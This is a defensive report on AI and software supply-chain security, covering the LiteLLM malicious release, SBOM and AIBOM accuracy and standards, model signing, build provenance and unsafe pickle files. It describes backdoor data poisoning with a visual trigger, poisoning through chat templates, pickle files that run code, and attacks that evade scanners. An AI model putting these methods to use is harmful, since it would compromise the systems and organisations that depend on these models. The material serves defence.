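No database search can find a malicious release that nobody has reported. The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC, and OSV's advisory is timestamped 16:15, more than five and a half hours later. PyPI had blocked the release about three hours before the advisory. A ministry that installed the package at 11:00 and checked its SBOM against OSV at noon would have found the release listed accurately in the SBOM but no warning about it in OSV.

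A scanner's results also depend on the database it uses. GitHub reviewed its advisory, *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026), on 25 March. The record shows no publication date in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue, so a scanner that used only that database could have missed the release for longer.

To keep such a release out, an organisation needs controls that work before installation. One is the cooldown that PyPI recommends. Another is a *lock file*, which records the exact version and hash of every dependency and makes the installer reject anything else. An SBOM contains much the same information but only describes what is already there. A lock file from before 24 March would have kept LiteLLM at an older version, unless a developer updated it during those two and a half hours. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version each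 time.

### How accurate the lists are

CISA and its partners write that if an SBOM doesn't include a vulnerable component, the recipient should be able to conclude that the vulnerability does not affect them. They also say that recipients can now expect accurate data, but research does not yet support this for Python, the language of most AI software.

Researchers measure the accuracy of a software bill of materials by its *precision*, the share of listed components that are really in the software, and its *recall*, the share of the software's components that are listed. If a program has 100 components and a tool lists 80, of which 60 are correct, precision is 60/80, or 75%, and recall is 60/100, or 60%. Low precision causes false alarms, but low recall is more dangerous because the buyer gets no alarm for a component missing from the list.

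Bhuiyan and colleagues tested four generators on 200 Python projects. They installed each project in a clean environment, recorded everything the installer fetched, and compared this with each tool's list. They also checked how often each tool gave the right version for the components it correctly found.

| Tool | Precision | Recall | Correct version, where the tool found the component |
|---|---|---|---|
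| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 44.4% | 66.4% | 69.8% |
| GitHub | 33.7% | 57.3% | 21.6% |
| Syft | 13.2% | 34.1% | 31.0% |
| Trivy | 20.3% | 32.3% | 27.4% |

Suppose 30 of the ministry's systems contain LiteLLM 1.82.7, and Microsoft's tool performs as well on them as it did on average in the test. About 20 of the lists would include LiteLLM, and about 14 would give the right version. With GitHub's tool, 17 would include LiteLLM and about four would give the right version. These figures are rough because accuracy varies between projects and a popular package may be easier to detect than an obscure one.

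Results were much better in other languages. Microsoft's tool found 98.4% of the components in Java projects, and GitHub's found 86.7% in JavaScript projects. However, every JavaScript project the researchers used had a lock file, which makes it easier to generate a bill of materials.

Python is harder partly because developers can declare dependencies in several files, or not declare them at all. A package's name may also differ from the name used in the code. For example, programs load opencv-python as "cv2". Bhuiyan and colleagues looked at 9,575 cases in which GitHub's tool had given no version for a Python package. In 62% of them, the developers had named the package in the main requirements file without specifying a version.

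Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, compared six tools that generate software bills of materials. They generated lists for 3,287 projects in October 2024 and again a year later with newer versions of the tools, 55,444 lists in all. For Python, two tools agreed on an average of 10% of packages in the first round and 8% in the second. Average agreement between the older and newer versions of the same tool was only 47%. An agency that updates its generator may therefore see components appear in or disappear from its lists even though the software has not changed.

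The 10% figure somewhat overstates the problem. Wang and colleagues divided the number of matching packages by the length of the longer list. If one tool lists ten direct dependencies and another lists those ten plus 90 transitive ones, their agreement is 10%, even though each list is correct within its own scope. The average also includes ScanCode, which found none of the dependencies in a separate accuracy test. Two of the better tools, gh-sbom and cdxgen, agreed on 33% of Python packages.

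The accuracy test used 100 Python projects that the researchers checked by hand. gh-sbom did best, with 74% precision and 59% recall, but it produced usable lists for only 36 of the projects. Microsoft's tool had 15% precision and 24% recall, far below its scores in the other study. Part of the difference is probably due to how the studies defined a correct answer. Wang and colleagues counted packages that they could find in a project's files and code, about seven per project, while Bhuiyan and colleagues counted everything the installer fetched. The low recall is harder to explain. In both studies, no tool found more than about two-thirds of the Python components.

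Results have been even worse for vulnerability searches. *The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python* (2024) measured how many known flaws a scan could find from each tool's list. The best tool averaged 17% precision and 21% recall. The generators have had two years of updates since then, so these figures may be out of date.

All of these tests used source code, which is the hardest starting point. Bhuiyan and colleagues used a clean installation as their answer key, which they produced with ordinary Python commands and which is close to what a supplier would record at build time. A ministry can therefore get much more accurate lists than these scores suggest if its contracts require suppliers to generate them from the finished build. It can check the generation-context field to see how the supplier says it generated the list.

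### Unread lists, partial lists and hosted services

On 9 July 2025, researchers from the Secure Software Supply Chain Center, an American academic group, met 12 people from six US government agencies. Hamer, Morrison and colleagues (2026) report the discussion in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* without naming the speakers or their agencies. The group was small and met a year before the new minimum elements came out, but the paper gives a rare account of what officials do with SBOMs.

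The officials complained that many suppliers resisted providing SBOMs. Some said they could not produce one, some sent partial ones, and some said only that they used open-source software, without naming it. One participant said their agency's size helped in negotiations, but smaller agencies did not have that advantage. Another had asked for the source code and generated an SBOM from a controlled build. This is probably the most reliable approach, though few suppliers of commercial AI would agree to it.

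VEX adoption has been slow. Participants said that companies do not write VEX statements unless told to, partly because publishing details of their vulnerabilities could expose them to lawsuits. They also saw a conflict of interest, since VEX began with a large supplier that wanted to reduce its support costs. Without VEX, the agencies combined information from public databases, paid services and internal intelligence.

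Critics also say that organisations collect SBOMs to satisfy a rule and never read them. Companies at earlier industry meetings described the lists as a box to tick, and the officials found the data of little use until they combined it with other sources. Allan Friedman, who helped start the US government's work on SBOMs and left CISA in 2025, accepts much of this. In an interview for RedMonk's *The BOM Explosion & Why PQC Stopped Being 10 Years Away* (2026), he called the lists basic hygiene and said that companies selling tools only for SBOMs had all changed course because "the point is not to have the SBOM, it's to use the SBOM". Friedman advises Spice Labs, the supply-chain security company that sponsored the interview.

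Friedman is less forgiving of suppliers that refuse, and thinks a company should be embarrassed to sell software for national security systems if it can't tell the buyer what is in it. That criticism is fair when a supplier refuses to look, but it applies less well to one that runs a standard tool in good faith and gets only two-thirds of the components.

Trent (2026) warns in *SBOMs Under Pressure* that AI coding assistants add code and dependencies that never reach a traditional software bill of materials (SBOM). An SBOM generated at build time should still include a new package, because the installer has to fetch it. Code that an assistant has copied into a program is harder to detect because it has no package name or version. CISA and its partners recommend recording copied code as a separate component, but developers can only do this if they know it was copied.

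Hosted services are the hardest case for the ministry, whose model runs on a cloud provider's servers. The provider may change its software many times a day, and CISA and its partners acknowledge that issuing a new SBOM for each change could overwhelm both providers and customers. They suggest that customers could instead request a snapshot through an automated interface, and they leave open whether SBOMs for hosted services need extra fields. In March, LiteLLM told customers of its hosted service, LiteLLM Cloud, that the malicious releases had not affected them. Customers without a current SBOM for the service had to rely on that statement.

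## Bills of materials for models and training data

Even a complete SBOM can omit most of what matters about an AI system. Suppose a contractor delivers a program that recognises military vehicles in photographs. The SBOM lists every software package correctly, but its only entry for the recognition model is a weights file with a name, a version and a hash. The ministry can't tell from that entry which model the contractor started from, which photographs were used to train it, or how often the program mistakes a truck for a tank.

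Two classifiers with the same packages can behave quite differently if they were trained on different photographs. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and therefore its hash, so the new hash doesn't show which *base model* the developer started from, and someone has to record that separately.

If a program queries a model hosted on a provider's servers, the program's software bill of materials (SBOM) will normally list the library that sends the queries but not the model. The provider can replace the model without any change to the program.

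An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models, datasets and their history to the SBOM. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten practitioners about what an AIBOM should contain. A lead data scientist wanted to see a model's licence, training data, known biases and accuracy, and how its developers had tested it. A machine-learning engineer at a startup said the company usually put documentation last and then spent a lot of time explaining what nobody had written down.

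### The G7's seven clusters

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published minimum elements for an AIBOM, which it calls an "SBOM for AI". CISA issued the document jointly with agencies from the other six G7 countries. Its 50 elements, grouped into seven clusters, add to those of an ordinary SBOM.

| Cluster | Elements | Subject | Example field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself | Dependency relationship, including whether one component derives from another |
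| System-level properties | 9 | The AI system as a whole | System data usage: for instance, whether anyone uses customers' data to improve the model |
| Models | 13 | Each model in the system | Model description, including the model it came from |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Data from any stage of the model's life | Dataset sensitivity: for instance, whether it includes national security data |
| Infrastructure | 2 | What the system needs in order to run | Infrastructure hardware: a link to a separate list of hardware components |
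| Security properties | 4 | Protections | Security controls, such as filters on what goes in and out |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Measurements | Security metrics, such as resistance to manipulation |

The base model has no field of its own and belongs in the model description, alongside the model's capabilities and limitations. An author can also record it as a dependency relationship. A ministry with hundreds of bills of materials should ask for the relationship, because software can follow a link much more reliably than it can interpret prose. Accuracy has no field either. The performance cluster covers security tests and operational figures such as uptime.

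For hosted models, the system's data-flow field can name the outside services it uses. An author without access to the weights should enter the weights' hash as unknown. The working group considered a field for how much a system can decide without a person, but left it out because countries may handle autonomy differently, including through safety requirements. A ministry that wants to know which of its agents run on a compromised model and what they can do unsupervised would have to record the agents' autonomy separately.

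The elements are voluntary, but *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morgan Lewis, advises companies to expect more requests for AIBOMs from businesses and governments.

### CycloneDX and SPDX 3

The G7 document describes what to record but does not specify a file format. CycloneDX and SPDX have both added ways to represent this information in a file.

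Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines CycloneDX 1.7, which treats a model as a type of component. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026) explains the details. A `pedigree` section lists the model's ancestors and any known descendants. A `modelCard` section lists the model's task, datasets, test results and known limitations. A dataset can appear inside the model card or as a separate component with its own identifier. The guide recommends separate components for most security purposes because they can record a dataset's full history.

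SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, adds an AI profile with 20 fields (five required) and a Dataset profile with 18 (six required).

| Information | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A general-purpose property, `tune_method` | `informationAboutTraining`, `hyperparameter` |
| How the dataset came about | The dataset component's description and pedigree | `dataCollectionProcess`, `dataPreprocessing`, `anonymizationMethodUsed` |
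| Sensitivity of the data | `classification` | `confidentialityLevel`, `hasSensitivePersonalInformation` |
| Test results | `performanceMetrics`, with the part of the test data and a confidence interval | `metric`, `metricDecisionThreshold` |

SPDX has more dedicated fields for how a dataset was collected and cleaned, while CycloneDX has a more detailed structure for test results. Rajbahadur and colleagues deferred configuration and deployment information to SPDX 3.1 because it was hard to capture.

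In a comparison of the two formats, *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that CycloneDX 1.6 had no counterpart for a base model or for test metrics. The researchers probably overlooked them, since the CycloneDX guide has worked examples of both in version 1.7 and dates the format's support for models to version 1.5.

A file can also follow the format and still be wrong. One example in the guide gives a model's score on a general-knowledge test as 58.2, with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72. Whoever wrote it seems to have confused the score with the 95% confidence level. A program that checks only the format would accept the entry.

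### An image classifier from a contractor

Suppose the contractor started from an invented open-weight model, open-vision-base, and fine-tuned it on two sets of photographs, one from the ministry and one from a commercial supplier. A shortened AIBOM, on the pattern of CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards*, might look like this:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
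  "metadata": {
    "component": {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "vehicle-classifier",
      "name": "vehicle-classifier",
      "version": "2.1",
      "hashes": [
        { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "(64 hexadecimal characters)" }
      ],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          {
            "type": "machine-learning-model",
            "name": "open-vision-base",
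            "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/open-vision-base@(commit)"
          }
        ]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "task": "image-classification",
          "datasets": [
            { "ref": "ministry-photos" },
            { "ref": "purchased-photos" }
          ]
        },
        "quantitativeAnalysis": {
          "performanceMetrics": [
            { "type": "accuracy", "value": "0.94", "slice": "contractor test set" }
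          ]
        },
        "properties": [
          { "name": "cdx:ai-ml:model:parameter:tune_method", "value": "sft" }
        ]
      }
    }
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "data",
      "bom-ref": "ministry-photos",
      "name": "Ministry vehicle photographs",
      "data": [{ "type": "dataset", "classification": "controlled" }]
    },
    {
      "type": "data",
      "bom-ref": "purchased-photos",
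      "name": "Commercial vehicle photographs",
      "data": [{ "type": "dataset", "classification": "private" }]
    }
  ]
}
```

The *commit* at the end of the base model's package URL identifies one state of the repository. Without it, the entry would cover every version the publisher has posted under that name. The value `sft` stands for supervised fine-tuning, which here means training on photographs labelled with the right answers. A full list would also give a hash for each dataset.

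The ministry can check some of these entries itself, but for others it has only the contractor's word.

| Entry | What the ministry can check | What rests on someone's word |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Whether the delivered file matches | Nothing |
| Base model | Whether the weights resemble those of the public model | Whether another model came in between |
| Ministry photographs | Whether the hash matches the set it supplied | Whether the contractor trained on that set |
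| Commercial photographs | The hash and contents, if the contractor hands over a copy | Who took and labelled them |
| Fine-tuning method | Little, unless it watches or repeats the training | The method, and that the contractor used no other data |
| Accuracy | Its own result, on photographs the contractor has never seen | The contractor's figure of 94% |
| Base model's training data, if listed | Very little | The publisher's account, which the contractor probably can't check either |

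The ministry can check most of the information about the delivered file, but much less of the information about its history. Omissions are particularly hard to spot. If the contractor used a third set of photographs and didn't list it, none of the checks in the middle column would be likely to reveal it.

### How much publishers disclose

A contractor can pass on only what the base model's publisher has disclosed. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (July 2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman measured how much publishers had disclosed about 97,940 Hugging Face models, all those with more than 100 downloads in a snapshot of 2.9 million. For each model, they ran an OWASP generator that gathers the information in the model's public repository and writes a CycloneDX file.

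The generator also gives each file a score out of 100. The format's required fields, general metadata and basic identification are worth 20 points each, the model card is worth 30, and links to outside material 10. The generator then deducts a percentage if too many important fields are missing.

The average score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7. These scores make the files look better than they are, because every file got full marks for the required fields, such as the format's name and version. The lowest score in the sample was 46.6, less than eight points below the average.

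| Field | Share of files that have it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Hyperparameters (training and model settings) | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Intended use, information about training, evaluation metrics | 0% |

The zeros probably result more from how the generator works than from what publishers left out. It is hard to believe that not one of nearly 98,000 repositories contained a test result, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction method may affect which fields appear. The differences between kinds of model are more informative. By their counts, 84% of the 1,082 image classifiers had a named dataset, compared with 38% of the text-generation models. Only 4% of the image classifiers had a safety-risk assessment.

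The contractor would therefore have a good chance of finding a named dataset for open-vision-base, though a name doesn't show what the dataset contains. The published counts do not cover the base-model field, which matters most for tracing, or private models such as the one-terabyte model that the ministry licenses.

Filling in the fields automatically leaves similar gaps. Rajbahadur and colleagues report that in a trial at a large software company, automatic collection filled 40% of the fields for other companies' models. Someone would have to ask the suppliers for the rest.

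### Adding test results

Nathanson and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory began with an ordinary AI bill of materials (AIBOM) in ten categories. They tested it on the laboratory's internal AI platform and completed one for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. They found that many entries depended on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and that filling in the form by hand would not work for large numbers of models. They concluded that an AIBOM should concentrate on verifiable information and accept "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer.

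Their replacement, the AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework, has 41 fields and gets much of its content from automated tests of the model. In a demonstration with a compressed version of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, the software accepted an intact weights file, rejected a copy in which the researchers had changed one byte, and blocked a file in a format that can run code.

The behavioural tests were much weaker. One probe is meant to detect whether a model has trained on particular texts by measuring how strongly it predicts their words. When the probe compared a contaminated text with a clean one, it ranked them correctly about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a setting that wrongly flags 5% of clean texts, it flagged half of the contaminated ones. But it also flagged 27% in a control run, where guessing would flag about 5%, so the sample of 30 was probably too small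 for reliable figures.

Nathanson and colleagues treat such results as a reason to look more closely at a model, not as a certificate. AIRS has a field for backdoor tests, but they report no detection rate for these tests. AIRS covers only text models, so the ministry could use its hash and file-format checks on the vehicle classifier but would need different behavioural tests.

### Adding signed claims

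Tests on a finished model do not show who supplied its training data. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Trusted AI Bill of Materials in which suppliers sign their claims and link them together. For the vehicle classifier, the contractor would sign the hash of each set of photographs and of the training code. The record of the training run would link to those signed entries, and the record of the weights to the training run. The ministry could then trace the weights back through these links to check whether anybody had changed a dataset or a file since its owner signed it.

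The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the company NquiringMinds, present this as a way to detect data poisoning. Like any signature, it can't reveal poisoning that happened before the signing, and they warn that "trusted" does not mean secure.

The TAIBOM paper compares TAIBOM with CycloneDX, SPDX and model cards on four tasks, such as tracing a software flaw to the models it affects, and judges TAIBOM better at all four. TAIBOM's own developers made this comparison from the designs, and the paper reports no measured trial. TAIBOM also has no procedure yet for withdrawing signed claims when a dataset turns out to be bad.

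Very large datasets are another open problem, because signing petabytes is slow. Safronov and colleagues suggest signing only a sample. But if the sample covers 1% of the data blocks, an attacker who alters one block at random has a 99% chance of picking an unsigned one.

In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested automatically generated AIBOMs in a simulated closed research network. They reported 98.7% reproducibility and 63% less manual oversight with a cancer-prediction model. They measured completeness, known vulnerabilities, reproducibility and running costs, but not whether the records would expose a dishonest supplier.

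### Tracing a compromised model

AIBOMs are most useful in practice when somebody discovers that a widely used model is compromised. If a researcher reports a backdoor in open-vision-base, the ministry can search the ancestors listed in its AIBOMs for that model. A search by hash would find only systems running the unaltered base model, while the ancestor search also finds the vehicle classifier, which has a different hash. The ministry could check in the same way whether any of its contractors had started from the fake OpenAI repository of May 2026.

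The search can miss systems if the record of a model's origins has a gap. Another contractor, for example, may have started from a different company's compressed copy of open-vision-base. The ministry will find that contractor's system only if the system's list, or the compressed copy's own AIBOM, names the original. Such intermediate models are common enough that the OWASP CycloneDX guide includes a real example, a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 that the company Unsloth prepared for its own training software.

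The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also counts distillation as part of a model's lineage. A distilled model need not contain any of the original's weights, so comparing the two files may not reveal the connection.

The search doesn't show whether the backdoor survived fine-tuning, so the ministry still has to test each system found or take it out of service. But it may have a handful to deal with instead of several hundred.

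The AIBOM does not help anyone detect a backdoor that is still undiscovered. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of tanks with a certain painted marking to the commercial collection and labels them as trucks. The contractor buys the collection in good faith, lists it, signs its hash and correctly reports 94% accuracy. Every entry is true, but the classifier may still identify any tank with that marking as a truck. The ministry's own tests would probably miss this too, unless the test photographs happened to include the marking.

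The G7 document says that an AIBOM is not sufficient by itself and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. As with an SBOM, this helps only with reported problems. An AIBOM is therefore mainly a tool for responding to incidents, so a ministry should prioritise getting the exact version of the base model, the hashes and the identity of every dataset, even if the supplier leaves many of the other fields empty. Morgan Lewis suggests that, for higher-risk uses, customers consider requiring an updated list whenever a model or dataset changes. With a hosted model, this might be the only way for the ministry to learn that the provider had replaced it.

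### Trade secrets and help for attackers

Suppliers have two reasons to resist disclosing their training data. How they select and prepare it is part of what they sell, and a list of sources could show an attacker where to plant poisoned material.

The US Commerce Department met a similar objection when it wrote its rule on connected vehicles. It first proposed requiring manufacturers and importers to file a bill of materials every year. After receiving comments that the information was sensitive, it dropped the requirement from the final rule, which took effect in March 2025. Companies now certify that they have checked their supply chains and keep the evidence in case the department asks to see it.

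A defence ministry could adopt the same arrangement for training data, but it couldn't search documents still in a supplier's files. A better compromise would be for the ministry to hold the names, versions and hashes, while the supplier keeps the detailed descriptions and shows them on request. CycloneDX already supports this by letting an author mark a dataset as private and link to a description that only authorised people can open.

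An AIBOM could help attackers, since anyone who learns that the vehicle classifier came from open-vision-base can download the base model and practise attacks on it. This justifies withholding the AIBOM from the public, but not from the customer. The ministry would also have to guard its collection of AIBOMs closely, because an intruder could use the same search to find every system with a particular weakness.

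How much a supplier discloses will depend largely on the ministry's bargaining position. The ministry is paying for the classifier's training, so it can make a full list of datasets a condition of the contract. The vendor of the one-terabyte model sells to a general market and has less reason to agree. The ministry may therefore have to accept "undisclosed" for most of that model's training data and put more effort into its own tests.

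## Signed models, build records and safe file formats

An AIBOM can record a model's hash. If the vendor has also signed that hash, the ministry can check that the file is the one the vendor signed without trusting the website, network or courier that delivered it. Software companies have signed their releases for decades, but the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published its common format for signing models only in 2025.

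### How model signing works

The format is called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe its contents. Suppose the vendor delivers the one-terabyte model as a folder with 200 files of weights and a few small files of settings. Signing and checking it takes five steps:

1. The vendor's software computes a hash of every file in the folder.
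2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, the *manifest*.
3. The vendor signs the manifest with its private key and stores the signature in a separate file, so the model itself stays unchanged.
4. The ministry checks the signature with the vendor's public key and confirms that the key belongs to a supplier it accepts.
5. The ministry hashes its own copy of each file and compares the results with the manifest. If any hash differs, it does not load the model.

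One signature covers the whole model folder because separate signatures would let an attacker combine files from two genuine releases. Hashing the files separately is still useful because several processors can do it at once. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing the model as soon as training ends and checking the signature again just before a server loads it. Otherwise, an insider could change the files in between unnoticed.

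The small files in a model's folder matter as much as the weights. For example, the chat template contains the text that the serving program wraps around each user's request, so an attacker who edits it can change the model's behaviour without altering the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and similar files. Signature checks that covered only the weights did not stop it, but checks that covered the entire folder would.

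A valid signature does not show that a model is safe. CoSAI treats each signature as a claim by a named party, and the claim may also cover how the developer made the model or how the model scored on a test. If a claim turns out to be false, the customer knows whom to stop trusting, but may already have been running a poisoned model for months.

### Sigstore and short-lived certificates

A thief who copies a vendor's private key can sign models in the vendor's name until somebody notices. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, reduces this risk by replacing the permanent key with a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model.

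Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a vendor can sign a model. The vendor's training system proves its identity by logging in, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a signing key to that identity. The system signs the model, and Sigstore enters the signature and certificate in a public log. The vendor then publishes the model with proof of the log entry, so customers can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

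The vendor can also check the log for models it did not release. The log helps the vendor discover misuse only if someone checks it, and it does not prevent misuse, because an intruder who takes over the training system's login can obtain a valid certificate.

A vendor may not want a public record of the models it signs for a defence customer, so OMS also accepts private Sigstore services, ordinary company certificates and plain key pairs.

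### Who signs models in 2026

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue, and CoSAI calls NGC the first major model site to do this at scale. The security company HiddenLayer, which helped write the signing format NVIDIA uses, says Google's Kaggle is adopting it too. According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the company also uses the format to sign *agent skills*, folders of instructions and scripts that an AI agent can load.

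Customers have been slower to check the signatures. KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models, in its usual configuration downloads the weights whenever a new copy of the model starts and does not verify them (Kliukovkin, 2026, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*). Kliukovkin has proposed adding signature checks, but in July 2026 the project was still reviewing the design.

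NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes a manual check in which the customer downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then runs a command that compares them. All three files come from NVIDIA's services, so an attacker who controlled those services might replace the certificate along with the model. A ministry should get the certificate once, by a separate route, and keep its own copy.

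The model in NVIDIA's example is Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. A valid signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but the customer still has to trust that NVIDIA started from Meta's real weights.

### Compressed copies

Many organisations run a *quantised* model, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. If an integrator converts the ministry's model from eight bits per weight to four, the file shrinks to roughly half a terabyte and its hash changes, so the vendor's signature no longer matches. The integrator can sign the new file, but that signature doesn't prove the file is a faithful conversion of the vendor's model.

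The ministry could check by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes, if it knew exactly how the integrator had done it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked for this information in the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. None of the 198 repositories that contained a usable file recorded enough to repeat the conversion.

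The figure is zero partly because the format has no field for the software environment the publisher used to make the file. Liu and Tsai also tried to recreate eight files from four of the repositories. After supplying two kinds of missing settings, they exactly reproduced seven on x86 processors and five on Arm processors. Changing a single compiler setting made the output identical on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

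A ministry can handle this mostly through contract terms that require the integrator to record the quantisation settings and hand over the calibration file used to guide the process. The ministry could also quantise the model in-house. Neither precaution helps if someone has designed the original weights to misbehave only after quantisation, because quantising them correctly will reproduce the harmful file.

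### What a build record contains

A *provenance* record describes how a file was made. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of industry rules for these records. It uses a format from in-toto, a project for documenting and signing each step in making software. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) notes that in-toto can also specify in advance who may carry out each step.

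The table uses the invented program report-search, with field names from SLSA's specification.

| Field | What the build system records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | The finished file and its hash | report-search |
| `buildType` | The kind of build process | The supplier's standard release procedure |
| `externalParameters` | Choices made outside the build system | The source repository and branch |
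| `resolvedDependencies` | Files fetched for the build | The exact source commit, and agent-kit 0.9.2 |
| `builder` | The system that ran the build | The supplier's hosted build service |
| `metadata` | Details of this run | Start and finish times |

The ministry has to compare these entries with what it expects. A correctly signed record showing that report-search came from a stranger's repository is a reason to reject the program. The record's list of dependencies may be incomplete, even at SLSA's highest build level, so the record doesn't replace an SBOM.

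SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels:

| Level | What the supplier does | Tampering it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | None |
| 1 | Provides a record of how it built the software | None, because the record is easy to forge, though it helps catch mistakes |
| 2 | Uses a hosted build system that creates and signs the record | Changes after the build |
| 3 | Uses a hardened system that separates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Changes during the build, including by insiders or with stolen credentials |

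Level 3 would have helped against the malicious LiteLLM releases. The attackers appear to have uploaded them directly with a stolen publishing token, and could not easily have forged a Level 3 build record. But the token alone was enough to publish the files, so Level 3 protects only customers whose software rejects releases without a valid record.

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) write in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that LiteLLM's legitimate build system produced the malicious code with valid signatures, but LiteLLM's own investigation points to a direct upload. The danger they describe is still real, because an attacker who controls a build system can make it produce false records with valid signatures.

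### Why training is harder to repeat than a build

For ordinary software, an outsider can guard against a compromised build system by rebuilding the program elsewhere and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai report that more than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux operating system, come out identical in continuous rebuild tests.

Training the same model twice can give different weights, even with the same data, code and machines. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of additions can affect the total. In Python, 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6, but (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001. The chips in a training run do not always add numbers in the same order, and the tiny differences build up over millions of steps.

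If the ministry paid to repeat the vendor's training run and got a different hash, it still would not know whether anyone had tampered with the model. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that SLSA and in-toto do not solve this problem, because the customer must instead trust whoever signs the training record.

The vendor can still make the record detailed. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes listing the datasets, training code, software versions, main settings, chips and log files, and binding them to the hash of the finished model. Preparing data and converting files are more predictable than training, so outsiders can repeat those steps and check the results by hash. The ministry then has to take only the training itself on trust.

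*SciCheck* (2026) has the trainer commit to a saved copy of the model after each *epoch*, or pass through the data, which makes it harder to invent a training history afterwards. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) combine signed records with processors that can attest to the software they are running, and test a prototype on two example pipelines. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, hardware-backed records of this kind do not yet exist at the scale of frontier training, so a ministry can't reasonably demand them from the vendor of a one-trillion-parameter model today, but it could ask for them on a small fine-tuning job.

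### Model files that run code

A file from an unknown publisher can be unsafe to open even if its signature is valid. The main danger comes from *pickle*, Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved data, and some of these can load and run Python functions. Developers use them to reconstruct complicated models, but an attacker can use them to run commands on the computer while the model is loading. Researchers have found pickle models that steal passwords or give an outsider remote control of the machine.

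*Safetensors*, which Hugging Face released in 2022, stores a model's weights as plain data, with no instructions for running functions. The loading program must already contain the code to build the model, which is less convenient for developers. The format has passed independent security audits. It does not protect against altered weights or malicious code elsewhere in the repository.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle file in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories. Comparing the two figures overstates the decline, because *DITTO* counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while *PickleBall* also included older ones. Newer models probably use pickle less, but the pickle files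 found in *DITTO* included some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

PyTorch, the main software for developing models, has a restricted loader that allows only a short list of functions and has been the default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. Kellas and colleagues found that the loader would reject at least one file in 15.4% of the 1,426 pickle-only repositories they checked. Some software developers have switched it off to keep their models working, so users may not have the protection they expect.

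*Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, Australian-led guidance that NCSC New Zealand also publishes, recommends file formats that can't run code and says they rarely have significant drawbacks. The simplest rule for a ministry is to refuse pickle files. If it needs a model that exists only in pickle, staff can convert it on an isolated machine and then wipe the machine.

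### What scanners catch

Scanners look for dangerous instructions in a file without running it. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) calls them the most widely deployed protection against malicious pickle models. Hugging Face shows the scanners' results on its website. In the study by Qin and colleagues, 8,859 pickle files had a result, and Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 of them safe, 2,998 worth caution and 21 unsafe.

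The 21 unsafe files made up 0.24% of the total, but this is not a rate of malicious files. Qin and colleagues counted all 21 as harmless when they used them to test scanners. Crude malware is also unlikely to be found in popular repositories, because somebody would probably have reported it.

A test of three existing scanners included 685 harmless files that Hugging Face had not scanned and two kinds of attack. In one, the attacker packages the file so that the scanner and the program that loads it read it differently. In the other, the attacker disguises which function the file will run.

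| Scanner | Harmless files it could scan | False alarms on those | Attack through packaging | Attack with a disguised function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
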